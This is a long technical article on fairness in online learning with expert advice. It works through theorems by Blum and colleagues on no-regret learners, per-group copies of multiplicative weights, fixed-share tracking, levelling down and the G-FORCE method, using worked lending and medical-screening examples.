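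They reasonably argue that nobody should refuse 800,000 good applicants for the sake of a ratio, but their alternative standard has an awkward result in the run above. The negative predictor is the best one for the minority, with 988 errors on that group. The learner makes about 996, so by this standard it serves the minority almost perfectly, even though it refuses 99% of the group's creditworthy members.

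Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a different replacement, a minimum rate that every group must reach. This would at least detect the harm to the minority, and would give the learner no reason to harm the majority. But a no-regret learner couldn't meet it here either, because it approves only about 1% of the creditworthy minority applicants and nothing it does in Phase II can change that.

### Which imbalance matters?

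The argument does not need an adversary that reads the learner's probabilities before choosing each outcome, which is hard to imagine in real lending. Suppose each minority applicant in Phase I repays with a fixed probability of 10%, whatever the learner does. The positive predictor errs on 90% of them and the negative predictor on 10%. As in Theorem 1, a no-regret learner must use the negative predictor for nearly all of these applicants, because everyone might default in Phase II. The learner therefore refuses nearly all the minority applicants who would have repaid, and Phase II continues as before. The outcomes follow one fixed distribution in each phase, so the adversary is oblivious.

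Unequal group sizes are also unnecessary. They matter in Theorem 2 only because the positive predictor errs on the whole minority in Phase II, which allows the learner to make so many errors. With a more accurate predictor, the same reasoning produces a large gap between groups of equal size. Blum and colleagues don't discuss this variant, but every step in it comes from their proofs.

In a hypothetical screening programme for a million people, half are from group A and half from group B, and a positive outcome means the person has the disease. One predictor is a test that is wrong for 1% of ill people and 1% of healthy people in each group. The other predicts that everyone is healthy.

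| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I: people who are ill | 250 of 50,000 | 0 of 50,000 |
| Phase II: people who are ill | 0 of 450,000 | 45,000 of 450,000 |

In Phase I, half a percent of group A is ill. The test errs on 1% of the group, so predicting that everyone is healthy makes half as many errors. A no-regret learner has to ignore the test for nearly everyone in group A, in case the disease never becomes more common, so it misses nearly all of the 250 cases.

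In Phase II the disease disappears from group A and reaches 10% of group B. If the learner now follows the test for group B, it misses 1% of the cases there, while its false negative rate for group A is about 100%. To narrow the gap, it would have to deliberately miss cases in group B. The test makes 10,000 errors over the whole run, and the learner has already made 250. To make no more errors than the test, it can miss at most 9,750 of group B's 45,000 cases, or 22%. This leaves a gap of at least 78 points between two groups of the same size.

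In general, if the better predictor errs on a fraction $\beta$ of people and Phase I is short, regret limits group B's false negative rate to about

$$\frac{\beta}{(1-b)\,r},$$

where $b$ is now group A's share of arrivals, whether or not it is the smaller group, and $r$ is the share of group B that is positive in Phase II. Here that is $0.01/(0.5 \times 0.1) = 20\%$, or 22% after allowing for the length of Phase I. A more accurate test leaves the learner less room to level down, so the gap gets larger, provided that the disease in group A is rare enough for the learner to ignore the test.

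These examples do need a group whose positives are few and arrive early. In Theorem 2, between 1 in 10,201 and 1 in 101 of the minority's arrivals are positive, depending on how often the learner reaches the threshold. In the screening example, 1 in 2,000 people in group A are positive. If another 10,000 people in group A fell ill in Phase II and the learner used the test for them, it would miss about 100, and the group's false negative rate would be $350/10{,}250$, or 3.4%, instead of 100%. The 250 people missed in Phase I would be harmed just as much, but they would add little to the rate.

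Positives are normally rare in medical screening, whereas a group in which hardly anybody repays is implausible in lending. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that for a cancer affecting under 1% of people, a classifier that never predicts cancer is more than 99% accurate. The usual response is to count a missed case as worse than a false alarm. In the screening example, this would keep the learner using the test in Phase I, but the same problem would return with a rarer disease.

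A learner can also equalize false negative rates by giving up the no-regret standard. A programme that used the test for everyone would have a false negative rate of 1% in both groups. If Phase I conditions had lasted for the whole run, it would have made about 7,500 more errors than one that assumed everyone was healthy, or 0.75% of decisions. Many health services would probably accept that. Research on learning under long-term constraints includes a similar trade-off. *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (2022) cites a proof by Mannor and colleagues that, when an adversary picks the constraints, a learner can't always have both vanishing average regret and vanishing average violations. The paper's own method keeps violations small but guarantees only a fixed fraction of the best achievable reward.

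### The balanced case

Blum and colleagues point out that their result can't extend to groups of equal size in which half of each group is positive, and they leave open which combinations of group size and positive share allow a learner to be fair. The screening example shows that equal sizes alone are not enough, but it doesn't settle what happens when positives are common in both groups. The stream behind Theorem 1 is balanced in this way, and a group-aware learner can be fair on it. But nobody seems to have proved that some no-regret learner can be fair on every balanced stream, or that none can.

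Most later papers study other questions or settings. Chzhen and colleagues and *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* (2021) build on Blum and colleagues' results on equalized error rates. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves impossibility results that cover false negative rates, but for learning from a fixed dataset. *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online* and *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (2019), among others, assume that people come from one fixed distribution.

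*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption, but there a small minority is a problem for a different reason. The learner has to estimate how fair each classifier is from the people who arrive, so the paper's regret bound gets worse as the smaller group shrinks. The learner in Theorem 2 doesn't have to estimate fairness, because it knows from the start that both predictors are perfectly fair, but it still can't equalize the false negative rates.

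## When does a separate learner for each group equalize errors?

False negative rates can stay far apart even when the learner knows each person's group, but overall error rates are easier to equalize. In their Theorem 3, Blum and colleagues prove that a group-aware learner can keep them nearly equal and still have low regret. The method is to run a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each group. When someone from group A arrives, the learner uses the probabilities of copy A, and afterwards it updates only copy A. In slightly simplified form:

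Suppose each predictor's average loss is the same in every group. For any $\alpha > 0$ and $\varepsilon < \alpha$, a learner that runs a separate copy of its algorithm for each group, with learning rate $\eta = \min(\varepsilon, \alpha/6)$, has average losses that differ by at most $\alpha$ between any two groups once each group has at least $6\ln d/(\eta\alpha)$ members. With $k$ groups, its $\varepsilon$-approximate regret is at most $6k\ln d/\varepsilon$.

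This holds in the worst case, even if the adversary chooses both who arrives and the outcomes. The theorem requires each group to have a minimum size but doesn't limit how unequal the groups may be. It also assumes that nobody belongs to more than one group. Blum and Lykouris later studied the case of overlapping groups.

### Tying each copy to its group's best predictor

Low regret means that a learner does not do much worse than the best predictor, but equal error rates also require that it not do much better. If copy A matched the best predictor while copy B beat it by a wide margin, neither copy would have any regret, but group A would have more errors per person.

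Multiplicative weights meets both requirements. Let $\hat L_g$ be the total expected loss of group $g$'s copy, and $L^*_g$ the total loss of the predictor that does best on that group. The usual regret bound, applied to one copy, gives the upper side:

$$\hat L_g \le (1+\eta)\,L^*_g + \frac{\ln d}{\eta}.$$

The lower side comes from the same weights. Each round multiplies the copy's total weight by the average of $(1-\eta)^{\text{loss}}$ over the predictors, weighted by the copy's probabilities. Because this function is convex, the average is at least $(1-\eta)^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the copy's expected loss in that round. The total weight starts at $d$, so it ends at $d(1-\eta)^{\hat L_g}$ or more. It also can't end above $d$ times the largest single weight, which belongs to the best predictor. Therefore

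$$d\,(1-\eta)^{\hat L_g} \;\le\; \text{final total weight} \;\le\; d\,(1-\eta)^{L^*_g},$$

and since $1-\eta$ is less than 1, $\hat L_g \ge L^*_g$. In the earlier three-round example with the income and history rules, the total weight ended at 0.75, which does lie between $2 \times 0.5^{1.63} = 0.65$ and $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

So a copy with a fixed learning rate never beats its group's best predictor. *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* points this out and credits it to earlier work. Blum and colleagues use a cruder estimate of how fast the total weight can shrink, and get only $\hat L_g \ge (1-4\eta)L^*_g$. This bound is enough for their theorem, but it makes the required group size much larger than necessary.

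### From the bound to equal error rates

Every predictor has the same error rate in both groups, so the same predictor is best for both (apart from ties), with some error rate $m$. By Blum and colleagues' bounds, the error rate in a group of $n$ people lies between $(1-4\eta)m$ and $(1+\eta)m + \ln d/(\eta n)$. If $n$ is the size of the smallest group, two groups can therefore differ by at most

$$5\eta m + \frac{\ln d}{\eta n}.$$

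Since $\eta \le \alpha/6$ and $m \le 1$, the first term is at most $5\alpha/6$. The second term is at most $\alpha/6$ when $n \ge 6\ln d/(\eta\alpha)$, so their sum is at most $\alpha$.

The same argument doesn't work for false negative rates. A copy's weights depend on all errors on its group, so the bounds determine roughly how many errors it makes but not how many of them are false negatives.

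The predictors need not be exactly fair. If each predictor's error rates differ by at most $\kappa$ between groups, then the lowest error rates available in the two groups also differ by at most $\kappa$, and the learner's gap is at most $\alpha + \kappa$. The gap can be much smaller. Suppose the income rule errs on 20% of group A and 30% of group B, and the history rule does the opposite. Both copies then settle on an error rate of about 20%, so the gap is smaller than under either rule. But if both rules err more often on group B, using separate copies cannot remove the gap. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not help when the predictors are far from fair.

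### Why one shared copy is not enough

A single copy for everybody can have very unequal error rates. Blum and colleagues show this in Theorem 4 with two predictors and four phases of equal length. In each phase only one group arrives, and one predictor is always right while the other is always wrong. The table shows expected errors for 4,000 people with $\eta = 0.1$:

| Phase | Who arrives | Predictor that is right | Errors, one shared copy | Errors, separate copies |
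|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1,000 from A | first | 7 | 7 |
| II | 1,000 from B | second | 994 | 7 |
| III | 1,000 from A | second | 7 | 994 |
| IV | 1,000 from B | first | 994 | 994 |

Over the whole run, each predictor errs on exactly half of each group, but the shared copy errs on less than 1% of group A and more than 99% of group B. By the end of Phase I, the first predictor has made 1,000 fewer errors than the second. This lead shrinks by one with each person in Phase II, so the shared copy keeps following the first predictor through almost the whole phase and errs on every person for whom it does so. The two predictors have made equally many errors by the start of Phase III, and the same thing happens with their roles reversed.

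With separate copies, each group has an error rate of 50%. The total stays at about 2,000 errors, so separation only moves errors from group B to group A. Group B gains as much as group A loses, so this isn't levelling down. There is also a good argument that group A's advantage was never fair, because the shared copy could switch quickly in Phase III only after the 994 errors on group B had used up the first predictor's lead. Blum and colleagues call it morally objectionable to use one group "as experimentation" to improve the service for another, which is in effect what the shared copy does.

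Theorem 4 covers every no-regret learner whose probabilities depend only on the differences between the predictors' total losses. These include multiplicative weights and "follow the perturbed leader", which adds random noise to the totals and follows the predictor with the lowest result. The gap can come arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points, but only because the groups arrive in blocks. In the stream behind Theorem 1, the two predictors also have equal error rates over the whole run, but the groups arrive randomly mixed and the gap is only about 25 points.

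Halfway through the four phases, the first predictor in these examples has been right about everyone in group A and wrong about everyone in group B. Its errors balance out by the end, but *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* argues that this isn't enough to call a predictor fair. The paper proposes that a predictor's error rates should be equal across groups at every point in the run. It shows that if the predictors meet this requirement, separate copies of the learner also have nearly equal error rates at every point.

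Taken literally, this requirement means that a predictor must have exactly the same loss on every person. When someone from group A arrives, group B's error rate doesn't change, so group A's can't change either. The unbiased predictor meets the requirement because it errs with a fixed probability, but an ordinary yes-or-no rule would have to be always right or always wrong. If losses never varied, the order of arrival wouldn't matter and a shared copy would do no harm. The paper acknowledges that the requirement may be impossible to meet exactly and suggests an approximate version, but leaves the details to later work.

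### The 8,000 people again

Separate copies also equalize the error rates in the stream behind Theorem 1. The figures below come from an idealized calculation, not from Blum and colleagues' paper. As before, the unbiased predictor errs exactly 25% of the time, and each copy follows whichever predictor has the lower total loss on its group so far.

| | Group A, shared | Group B, shared | Group A, separate | Group B, separate |
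|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 62.5% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Error rate | 37.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Errors | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Copy B follows the negative predictor through Phase I and makes no errors, while the unbiased predictor makes 500 errors on the group. In Phase II the negative predictor's lead shrinks by 0.75 errors per person, so it lasts for 667 people. Copy B refuses all 667 and then a quarter of the remaining 1,333, for a total of 1,000 wrongful refusals.

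Actual copies of multiplicative weights give almost the same results. With $\eta = 0.05$ and people evenly mixed within each phase, both groups have an error rate of 25.3%, but their false negative rates are 26% and 50%.

The gap in false negative rates has reversed and now puts group B at a 25-point disadvantage. The gap in false positive rates has doubled, from 12.5 points to 25. Half of each group is positive, so a group's error rate is the average of its two rates, and rates of 25% and 25% give the same error rate as rates of 50% and 0%. A lender that wanted to stop refusing creditworthy people from group A would consider this change an improvement, but creditworthy people in group B are twice as likely to be refused as before.

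### How large must each group be?

The minimum group size in Theorem 3 is demanding. With 10 predictors, an allowed gap of 6 percentage points and $\eta = 0.01$, each group needs

$$\frac{6 \ln 10}{0.01 \times 0.06} \approx 23{,}000$$

members. If a minority makes up 1% of arrivals, the guarantee applies only after about 2.3 million people.

Small groups are a problem because each copy learns only from its own group. While getting started, a copy can make up to $\ln d/\eta$ extra errors, or about 230 in this case, regardless of the group's size. An extra 230 errors would raise the error rate by 1 percentage point in a group of 23,000 people, but by 23 points in a group of 1,000.

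Suppose that one of the 10 predictors is always right and the other nine are always wrong, and that 100,000 people arrive, 1% of them from the minority. Each group's copy makes about 230 errors before it finds the good predictor, so the error rate is 23% in the minority and 0.2% in the majority. A single shared copy would make about 230 errors in total, and if the groups arrived evenly mixed, both would have an error rate of about 0.2%. Separate copies protect people from a bad order of arrival, but they can create a gap between the groups when the order is harmless.

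A higher learning rate shortens the start. With $\eta = 0.1$, the minority's error rate in this example would be only about 2%. But Theorem 3 requires $\eta \le \alpha/6$, so at that rate it guarantees only that the gap is at most 60 percentage points.

The sharper lower bound gives a much tighter limit on the gap. *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* shows that if the learner knows the size of each group in advance and sets each copy's learning rate accordingly, the gap is at most $\sqrt{\ln d/n}$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group. Having 640 people in that group is then enough to keep the gap within 6 points.

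Group sizes are seldom known in advance, so the learner can instead lower a copy's learning rate each time a member of that group arrives. The full version of *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* analyzes this case. With a falling rate, a copy can do slightly better than the best predictor, so the guaranteed limit on the gap is 1.5 times as large, and the minimum group size needed to keep the gap within 6 points rises to about 1,440 people. A group that makes up 1% of arrivals would reach that size after about 144,000 arrivals.

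Using a separate copy of the learner for each group may reduce accuracy more for the minority than overall. The copies' regret bounds add up, so each additional group adds at most one more copy's start-up regret. With well-chosen learning rates, the total regret for two groups of equal size is at most about 1.4 times the bound for one shared learner.

### Equal error rates without equal treatment

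Separate copies of the learner for each group can behave almost exactly like the racist admissions officer in Blum and colleagues' warning about equalized error rates, even if no one intends it.

Suppose a college has one predictor that admits everyone and one that rejects everyone. It receives 1,000 applicants from each group, and half of each group is qualified. In group A, the first 100 applicants are all qualified, the next 800 alternate between unqualified and qualified, and the last 100 are all unqualified. Group B arrives in the reverse order, so its first 100 applicants are all unqualified and its last 100 are all qualified. Each predictor has the same error rate, false negative rate and false positive rate in both groups.

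With $\eta = 0.1$, copy A quickly learns to admit everyone, and the alternating applicants don't change this. It admits nearly 99% of both qualified and unqualified applicants in group A, while copy B rejects nearly 99% of both in group B. The error rate is 50% in both groups, and the learner makes only about one more error than the best predictor, so the result fully meets the standards of Theorem 3. *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online* makes the same criticism of separate copies: in the worst case, the false positive rate could be 100% in one group and 0% in the other.

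Changing the loss doesn't necessarily help. Theorem 3 holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so a lender that loses 700 dollars on a default and forgoes 300 on a wrongful refusal could weight the two errors in that proportion. If its predictors were fair by this measure, running a separate copy of the algorithm for each group would equalize the average cost of mistakes per applicant. But this is the cost to the lender, and a creditworthy person who is refused a loan may weigh the errors very differently.

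Blum and colleagues don't claim that equalized error rates suit every case. Besides medicine, they suggest using the measure in speech recognition, recommender systems and online advertising. One NIPS reviewer of the paper thought the measure unrealistic, or even unfair, in many real situations, and another wanted a worked example showing why it suits speech recognition or recommendations. Speech recognition is probably the most convincing of the three suggestions outside medicine, because any misheard word is a nuisance to the speaker. In lending and admissions, the person being judged usually minds one kind of error much more than the other.

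There is a little evidence from real data. *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online* trained five ordinary classifiers on each of three datasets: incomes in the US, credit applicants in Germany, and criminal defendants assessed by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The researchers then ran separate copies of multiplicative weights on people whom the classifiers had not seen, in random order. The table gives the gaps between two groups, in percentage points:

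| Dataset | Error rate gap, single classifiers | Error rate gap, separate copies | False negative gap, single classifiers | False negative gap, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes | 5.8 to 6.2 | 7.4 | 2.6 to 21.4 | 16.3 |
| German credit | 9.0 to 28.0 | 9.3 | 0 to 77.0 | 20.7 |
| COMPAS | 1.0 to 1.9 | 1.6 | 24.0 to 34.0 | 26.4 |

The gap in error rates between groups was at most about one percentage point larger for the copies than for their most unequal classifier, roughly as the result for approximately fair predictors would suggest. Theorem 3 gives no guarantee here because the experiment used a learning rate of 0.35. The German results are also uncertain, since only about 44 of the 300 people in the test belonged to the smaller group.

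The gaps in false negative rates are much larger, but most of the single classifiers also had large gaps, so the experiment doesn't show that separate copies made these rates less equal. Separate copies can still leave a large gap, though. With separate copies, the error rates of the two groups of COMPAS defendants differed by less than 2 percentage points, while their false negative rates differed by 26.

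## Why must each group's learner do no better than the best fixed predictor?

Separate copies of multiplicative weights give two groups similar error rates because each copy makes about as many errors as the best single predictor for its group. Other learners can make far fewer errors than that predictor when the best predictor changes over time. This is normally an advantage, but Blum and colleagues conclude that the learner should be "good but not too good". They prove in their Theorem 5 that doing better can make the groups' error rates unequal, even with a separate copy of the learner for each group.

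### Tracking the best predictor

Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best single predictor over the whole run. If conditions change, every single predictor may do badly, so a learner can match the best one and still do badly. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, set a harder standard. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes it as splitting the run into segments, selecting a predictor for each segment, and adding up their losses. The learner's shifting regret is its loss minus the lowest total that this procedure can reach with a limited number of switches. The learner is not told where the segments begin.

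Herbster and Warmuth's fixed-share method does this by adding a step to multiplicative weights. After each update, it moves a small fraction of each predictor's weight to the others, so no predictor's weight becomes negligible. Under plain multiplicative weights, a predictor that has made 1,000 more errors than its rival needs 1,000 rounds in which it is right and the rival is wrong to reach equal weight. Under fixed share with two predictors, $\eta = 0.1$, and 0.1% of each predictor's weight moved per round, the worse predictor's probability never falls below about 1%, and it can reach equal weight in about 40 such rounds.

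### 2,000 people in each group

If a learner has vanishing approximate regret against sequences of predictors that switch at most twice, running a separate copy of it for each group can still produce group error rates that differ by at least $\alpha$, for any $\alpha < 1/2$ (Theorem 5).

The adversary uses two predictors, and exactly one of them is right about each person. Group A arrives first. For each person, the adversary makes the predictor with the higher probability wrong, so any learner's expected error is at least one half. Group B then arrives in two blocks:

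- In the first block, the second predictor is always right. The block contains as many people as the first predictor got wrong in group A.
- In the second block, the first predictor is always right. The block contains as many people as the second predictor got wrong in group A.

Each predictor therefore makes the same number of errors in both groups. With 2,000 people per group, the predictors take turns being wrong about group A, so each errs 1,000 times there, and group B's blocks contain 1,000 people each. The table shows the expected errors, using the settings above:

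| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either predictor alone | 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 (50%) | 0 points |
| Multiplicative weights, separate copies | 1,026 (51%) | 1,000 (50%) | 1 point |
| Fixed share, separate copies | 1,026 (51%) | 65 (3%) | 48 points |

More than half of fixed share's errors in group B come just after the switch, and these errors add less to the group's error rate as the run gets longer. A sequence of predictors that switches once makes no errors on group B, so a learner with vanishing shifting regret has an error rate on group B that approaches zero, while group A's error rate stays at one half or more.

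The adversary doesn't need to know the learner's probabilities. If it tossed a coin for each person in group A to decide which predictor is right, every learner would still be wrong half the time on average.

### Is an improvement for group B discrimination?

Fixed share makes 935 fewer errors on group B than multiplicative weights does, and no more on group A, so it seems strange to call this discrimination. Blum and colleagues give medical treatment as an example of a good use for equalized error rates. If each error were a wrong treatment, a hospital that chose multiplicative weights to equalize error rates would mistreat 935 more people in group B without helping anyone in group A.

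This is levelling down, which Mittelstadt and colleagues compare to abolishing public housing so that everyone has an equal share of it. Someone who values equality for its own sake has to call levelling down an improvement in at least one respect. Many philosophers reply that an outcome can't be better if it is better for nobody.

A defender of equal error rates could cite Kuppler and colleagues, quoted by Mittelstadt and colleagues, who argue that there is no obvious reason why some people should deserve or need a higher chance of prediction errors than others. Group A's members don't deserve or need more errors, but that isn't a reason to make more errors on group B. Group A's error rate is high because neither predictor works for it, and no way of switching between them does either.

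The defender has a better answer when people compete for something scarce. Suppose a college has 100 scholarships and gives them to the applicants it predicts will do best. If its predictions are nearly perfect for group B and no better than chance for group A, it can pick out the strong applicants in group B but not in group A. Strong applicants in group A may then lose scholarships to group B, even though their own group's error rate hasn't changed. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some levelling down over scarce resources. Their example is college sport, where most colleges could not afford to fund women's teams at the level of the most prestigious men's teams.

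Equality can also put pressure on whoever runs the system. When opponents of same-sex marriage sued to block it, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled the state's law. Mittelstadt and colleagues count this as a justified use of levelling down, because it was temporary and meant to extend marriage to more people. Similarly, a regulator could forbid a lender to improve its predictions for group B until it finds better predictors for group A. This makes sense only if better predictors for group A exist, and in Theorem 5 the learner has no other predictors to choose from.

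So the case for holding back the better learner depends on how the predictions are used. It is plausible for scholarships but weak for medical treatment, where a correct decision for one patient usually takes nothing from another.

Other standards of fairness would allow fixed share here. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down. If group B's baseline is the 3% error rate that it can have without raising group A's, the 48-point gap has to stay. Under a maximin rule, which compares methods only by how the worst-off group fares, the two methods are equally good, because group A has a 51% error rate under both. But a rule that sounds less egalitarian doesn't always prevent levelling down. According to *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), equalizing the share of each group above some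 minimum standard could lower that share in every group.

Tracking can even make groups more equal on a different fairness measure, the false negative rate, as in the example of the 8,000 loan applicants from Theorem 1. Separate copies of multiplicative weights give both groups an error rate of 25%, but the false negative rate is 25% in group A and 50% in group B. Ideal tracking copies would switch as soon as group B began to repay, which would bring both false negative rates to 25%. They would make 500 errors on group B instead of 1,000, so the error rates would be 25% in group A and 12.5% in group B. A lender that wanted to treat creditworthy applicants equally should prefer the tracking copies, even though their error rates are unequal.

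Some later researchers consider tracking necessary. *Dynamic Environment Responsive Online Meta-Learning with Fairness Awareness* (2024) argues that low regret against a fixed model means little in a changing environment, because the fixed model may do badly. According to *Towards Fair Disentangled Online Learning for Changing Environments* (2023), the first method to address fairness in such environments, FairSAOML, was inspired by expert tracking. This line of work treats fairness as a separate constraint whose violations it tries to limit, instead of relying on fair predictors to produce a fair learner. But if the constraint were equal error rates over the whole run, a learner in the setting of Theorem 5 could still satisfy it only by making more errors on group B.

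### How far ahead can an ordinary learner get?

A learner with no tracking step may still slightly beat the best fixed predictor, and whether error rates stay equal across groups depends on the size of that margin. Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate never beats it, and Gofer and Mansour (2016) proved the same for a broad class of learners with fixed learning rates. They could not see how to extend their analysis to learning rates that change during the run.

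Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi solve this problem in *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning*. One of their main examples is Hedge, a close relative of multiplicative weights that multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$. If the learning rate falls over time as $2\sqrt{\ln d/(t+1)}$, then on every sequence

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{T \ln d} \;\le\; \text{regret} \;\le\; \sqrt{T \ln d}.$$

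For 10,000 people and 10 predictors, $\sqrt{T \ln d}$ is about 152. The learner therefore makes at most 76 fewer and at most 152 more errors than the best predictor, so its error rate is between 0.8 percentage points lower and 1.5 points higher.

A falling rate can produce a small gain because the same lead has less effect on the learner's probabilities later in the run. Suppose one of two predictors is always right in the first half and always wrong in the second, while the other does the opposite. The first predictor's lead rises and then shrinks. With a fixed learning rate, the learner's probabilities depend only on the size of the lead. For any given lead, the learner's expected errors in the round on the way up and the round on the way down add up to exactly 1, and the leading predictor also makes one error over those two rounds. With a falling rate, the learner gives the leader less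 weight on the way down, when the leader is wrong, so its two expected errors add up to less than 1.

Guzmán and colleagues prove that for two predictors and a learning rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$, the best possible sequence for the learner is almost exactly this one. It differs only in two middle rounds, where both predictors are right. Over 10,000 rounds of that best sequence, each predictor errs 4,999 times and the learner about 4,933 times. A tracking method would avoid nearly all of these errors.

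Other kinds of adaptation are also safe. Some learners set their learning rate according to how many errors the best predictor has made so far. This lowers their regret when the problem is easy. If the best of 10 predictors makes 200 errors, the method that Guzmán and colleagues analyze can make only about 6 fewer.

### Unknown group sizes

These results also make separate copies more practical. To get the smallest gap the data permit, each copy needs a fixed rate of about $\sqrt{\ln d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of people in its group. Guzmán and colleagues point out that the learner would have to know $n$ in advance, which is a much stronger requirement than knowing the total length of the run.

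Hedge can make many more errors if its learning rate is set for the wrong number of people. Suppose one of 10 predictors is always right and the other nine are always wrong. If a copy of Hedge uses a rate set for 10,000 people but only 400 arrive, it makes about 150 errors, or 38%. With the right rate for 400 people, it would make about 30, or 8%. Using a rate that falls over time removes the need to guess how many people will arrive.

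### Fairness at every point in time

A falling rate also gives a figure for Guzmán and colleagues' stricter standard, under which each predictor's error rates must be equal across groups at every point in the run. If the predictors meet it, the learner's error rates at every point differ by at most

$$\frac{3}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of people who have arrived so far from the smaller group. With 10 predictors, this is 23 percentage points after 100 people and 2.3 points after 10,000. The early members of a small group therefore get little protection.

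The predictors in Theorem 5 don't meet this stricter condition. After the first 1,000 people in group B, the first predictor has been wrong about all of them but only half of group A. If predictors met the condition exactly, their losses would never vary, so the same predictor would be best throughout and tracking wouldn't help.

But the condition can realistically hold only approximately, and that isn't enough to make tracking safe. Suppose a million people from each group arrive, evenly mixed. In group A, the adversary again makes the more trusted predictor wrong each time. In group B, the two predictors take turns being right for blocks of 1,000 people. After the first 50,000 people in each group, both predictors' error rates stay within 1 percentage point of 50% in both groups. Fixed share, with the same settings as before, errs on 51% of group A and about 5% of group B.

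### Methods that fail without meaning to track

A learner can behave like a tracking method even if nobody designed it as one. Guzmán and colleagues show this for a variant of "follow the regularized leader", a family of methods that includes Hedge. These methods make the choice that minimizes the total loss so far plus a penalty for extreme choices.

In the example, the learner forecasts a probability $p$ for an outcome $y$ that is 0 or 1, and its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(p-y)^2$. The outcome is always 0 in the first half of the run and always 1 in the second. The best fixed forecast is 0.5, which loses 1/8 per round. The standard method stores the full loss curve from every round, so its updates take longer to compute as the run goes on. The linearized variant saves time by replacing each curve with a straight line of slope $p-y$.

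This gives the learner's good forecasts little influence on its later ones. While the forecast is close to 0 and the outcome is 0, the slope is almost zero, so even thousands of these rounds have little effect. When the outcome changes to 1, the slope is suddenly close to $-1$, and relatively few rounds outweigh the first half. The learner therefore switches quickly, and its total loss is at least $3T/64$ below that of the best fixed forecast, apart from a term that grows only like $\sqrt{T}$.

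Suppose a learner runs separate copies of this variant for two groups. Group B's outcomes follow the pattern above, and group A's are an unpredictable mix of zeros and ones in equal numbers. Every fixed forecast has the same average loss in both groups. But over a long run, group A's copy loses at least about 8/64 per person, while group B's loses at most about 5/64.

Linearizing makes no difference to a learner that divides probability among predictors, because its expected loss is already linear in those probabilities. Such a learner can still fail if it applies the falling learning rate incorrectly. Hedge uses the current rate to recalculate every weight from the predictors' total losses. A variant of online mirror descent, another standard method, keeps the old weights and applies the current rate only to the newest loss. Guzmán and colleagues cite a proof by Orabona and Pál that this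 variant's regret can grow in proportion to $T$. A group's copy of it could therefore do much worse than the group's best predictor, which would also make the groups' error rates unequal.

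## Do the failures persist when people arrive at random?

The unfairness in Theorems 1 and 2 depends on the order in which outcomes arrive. When people arrive at random, a shared learner with fair predictors soon treats both groups alike, but separate learners may not. If the groups have different base rates (shares of people with a positive outcome), a different predictor may be most accurate for each. When each learner follows its own group's best predictor, false negative and false positive rates can differ greatly between the groups.

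### Fair predictors, different base rates

Suppose a lender receives 9,000 applicants from group A, of whom 70% repay, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 30% repay, all in random order. It has two predictors, and both satisfy equalized odds. In either group, the lenient rule refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants and approves 30% of those who would default. The strict rule refuses 30% and approves 10%. The table shows the result once the learners have settled on a rule:

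| | Group A, either learner | Group B, shared learner | Group B, separate learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule followed | lenient | lenient | strict |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Error rate | 16% | 24% | 16% |

The shared learner satisfies equalized odds, but the separate learners don't, even though their error rates are equal across the two groups. The separate learners make 80 fewer errors on group B than the shared learner does, but they refuse 90 of the group's 300 creditworthy applicants, while the shared learner refuses 30.

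In general, suppose the strict rule's false negative rate is higher by $\Delta_N$ and the lenient rule's false positive rate is higher by $\Delta_P$. The lenient rule makes fewer errors on a group if the group's base rate is above

$$\frac{\Delta_P}{\Delta_N+\Delta_P},$$

which is 50% here. Separate learners treat the groups differently whenever one base rate is above this threshold and the other is below it. Giving one kind of error more weight moves the threshold but doesn't remove it.

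The base rates matter here only because they affect which rule each learner chooses. If group B's repayment rate rose to 60%, its learner would eventually switch to the lenient rule and the gap would disappear, even though the predictors stayed the same.

### How G-FORCE works

A learner could avoid this problem by keeping track of false negatives and false positives separately. *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online*, by Sun, Ramirez, Cuesta-Infante and Veeramachaneni, proposes a method called G-FORCE that does so. It keeps four sets of multiplicative weights, one for each combination of group and outcome. The difficulty is that the learner knows an applicant's group but not yet the outcome, so it has to guess which of the group's two sets to use. For an applicant from group B, a round goes like this:

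1. The learner picks the positive set with probability $q_{B,+}$ and the negative set with probability $q_{B,-} = 1 - q_{B,+}$.
2. It draws a predictor according to the weights in that set and follows it.
3. After seeing the outcome, it updates only the set that matches the outcome, whichever set it used.

When the learner picks the wrong set, its expected loss usually rises. The paper calls the difference the cross-instance cost. If the true outcome is $y$ and the learner picked the set for the other outcome $y'$, the cost is

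$$\alpha_{z,y'} = \sum_f \pi_{f,z,y'}\,\ell_f \;-\; \sum_f \pi_{f,z,y}\,\ell_f ,$$

where $z$ is the group, $\ell_f$ is predictor $f$'s loss on this person, and $\pi_{f,z,y}$ is its share of the weight in the set for group $z$ and outcome $y$.

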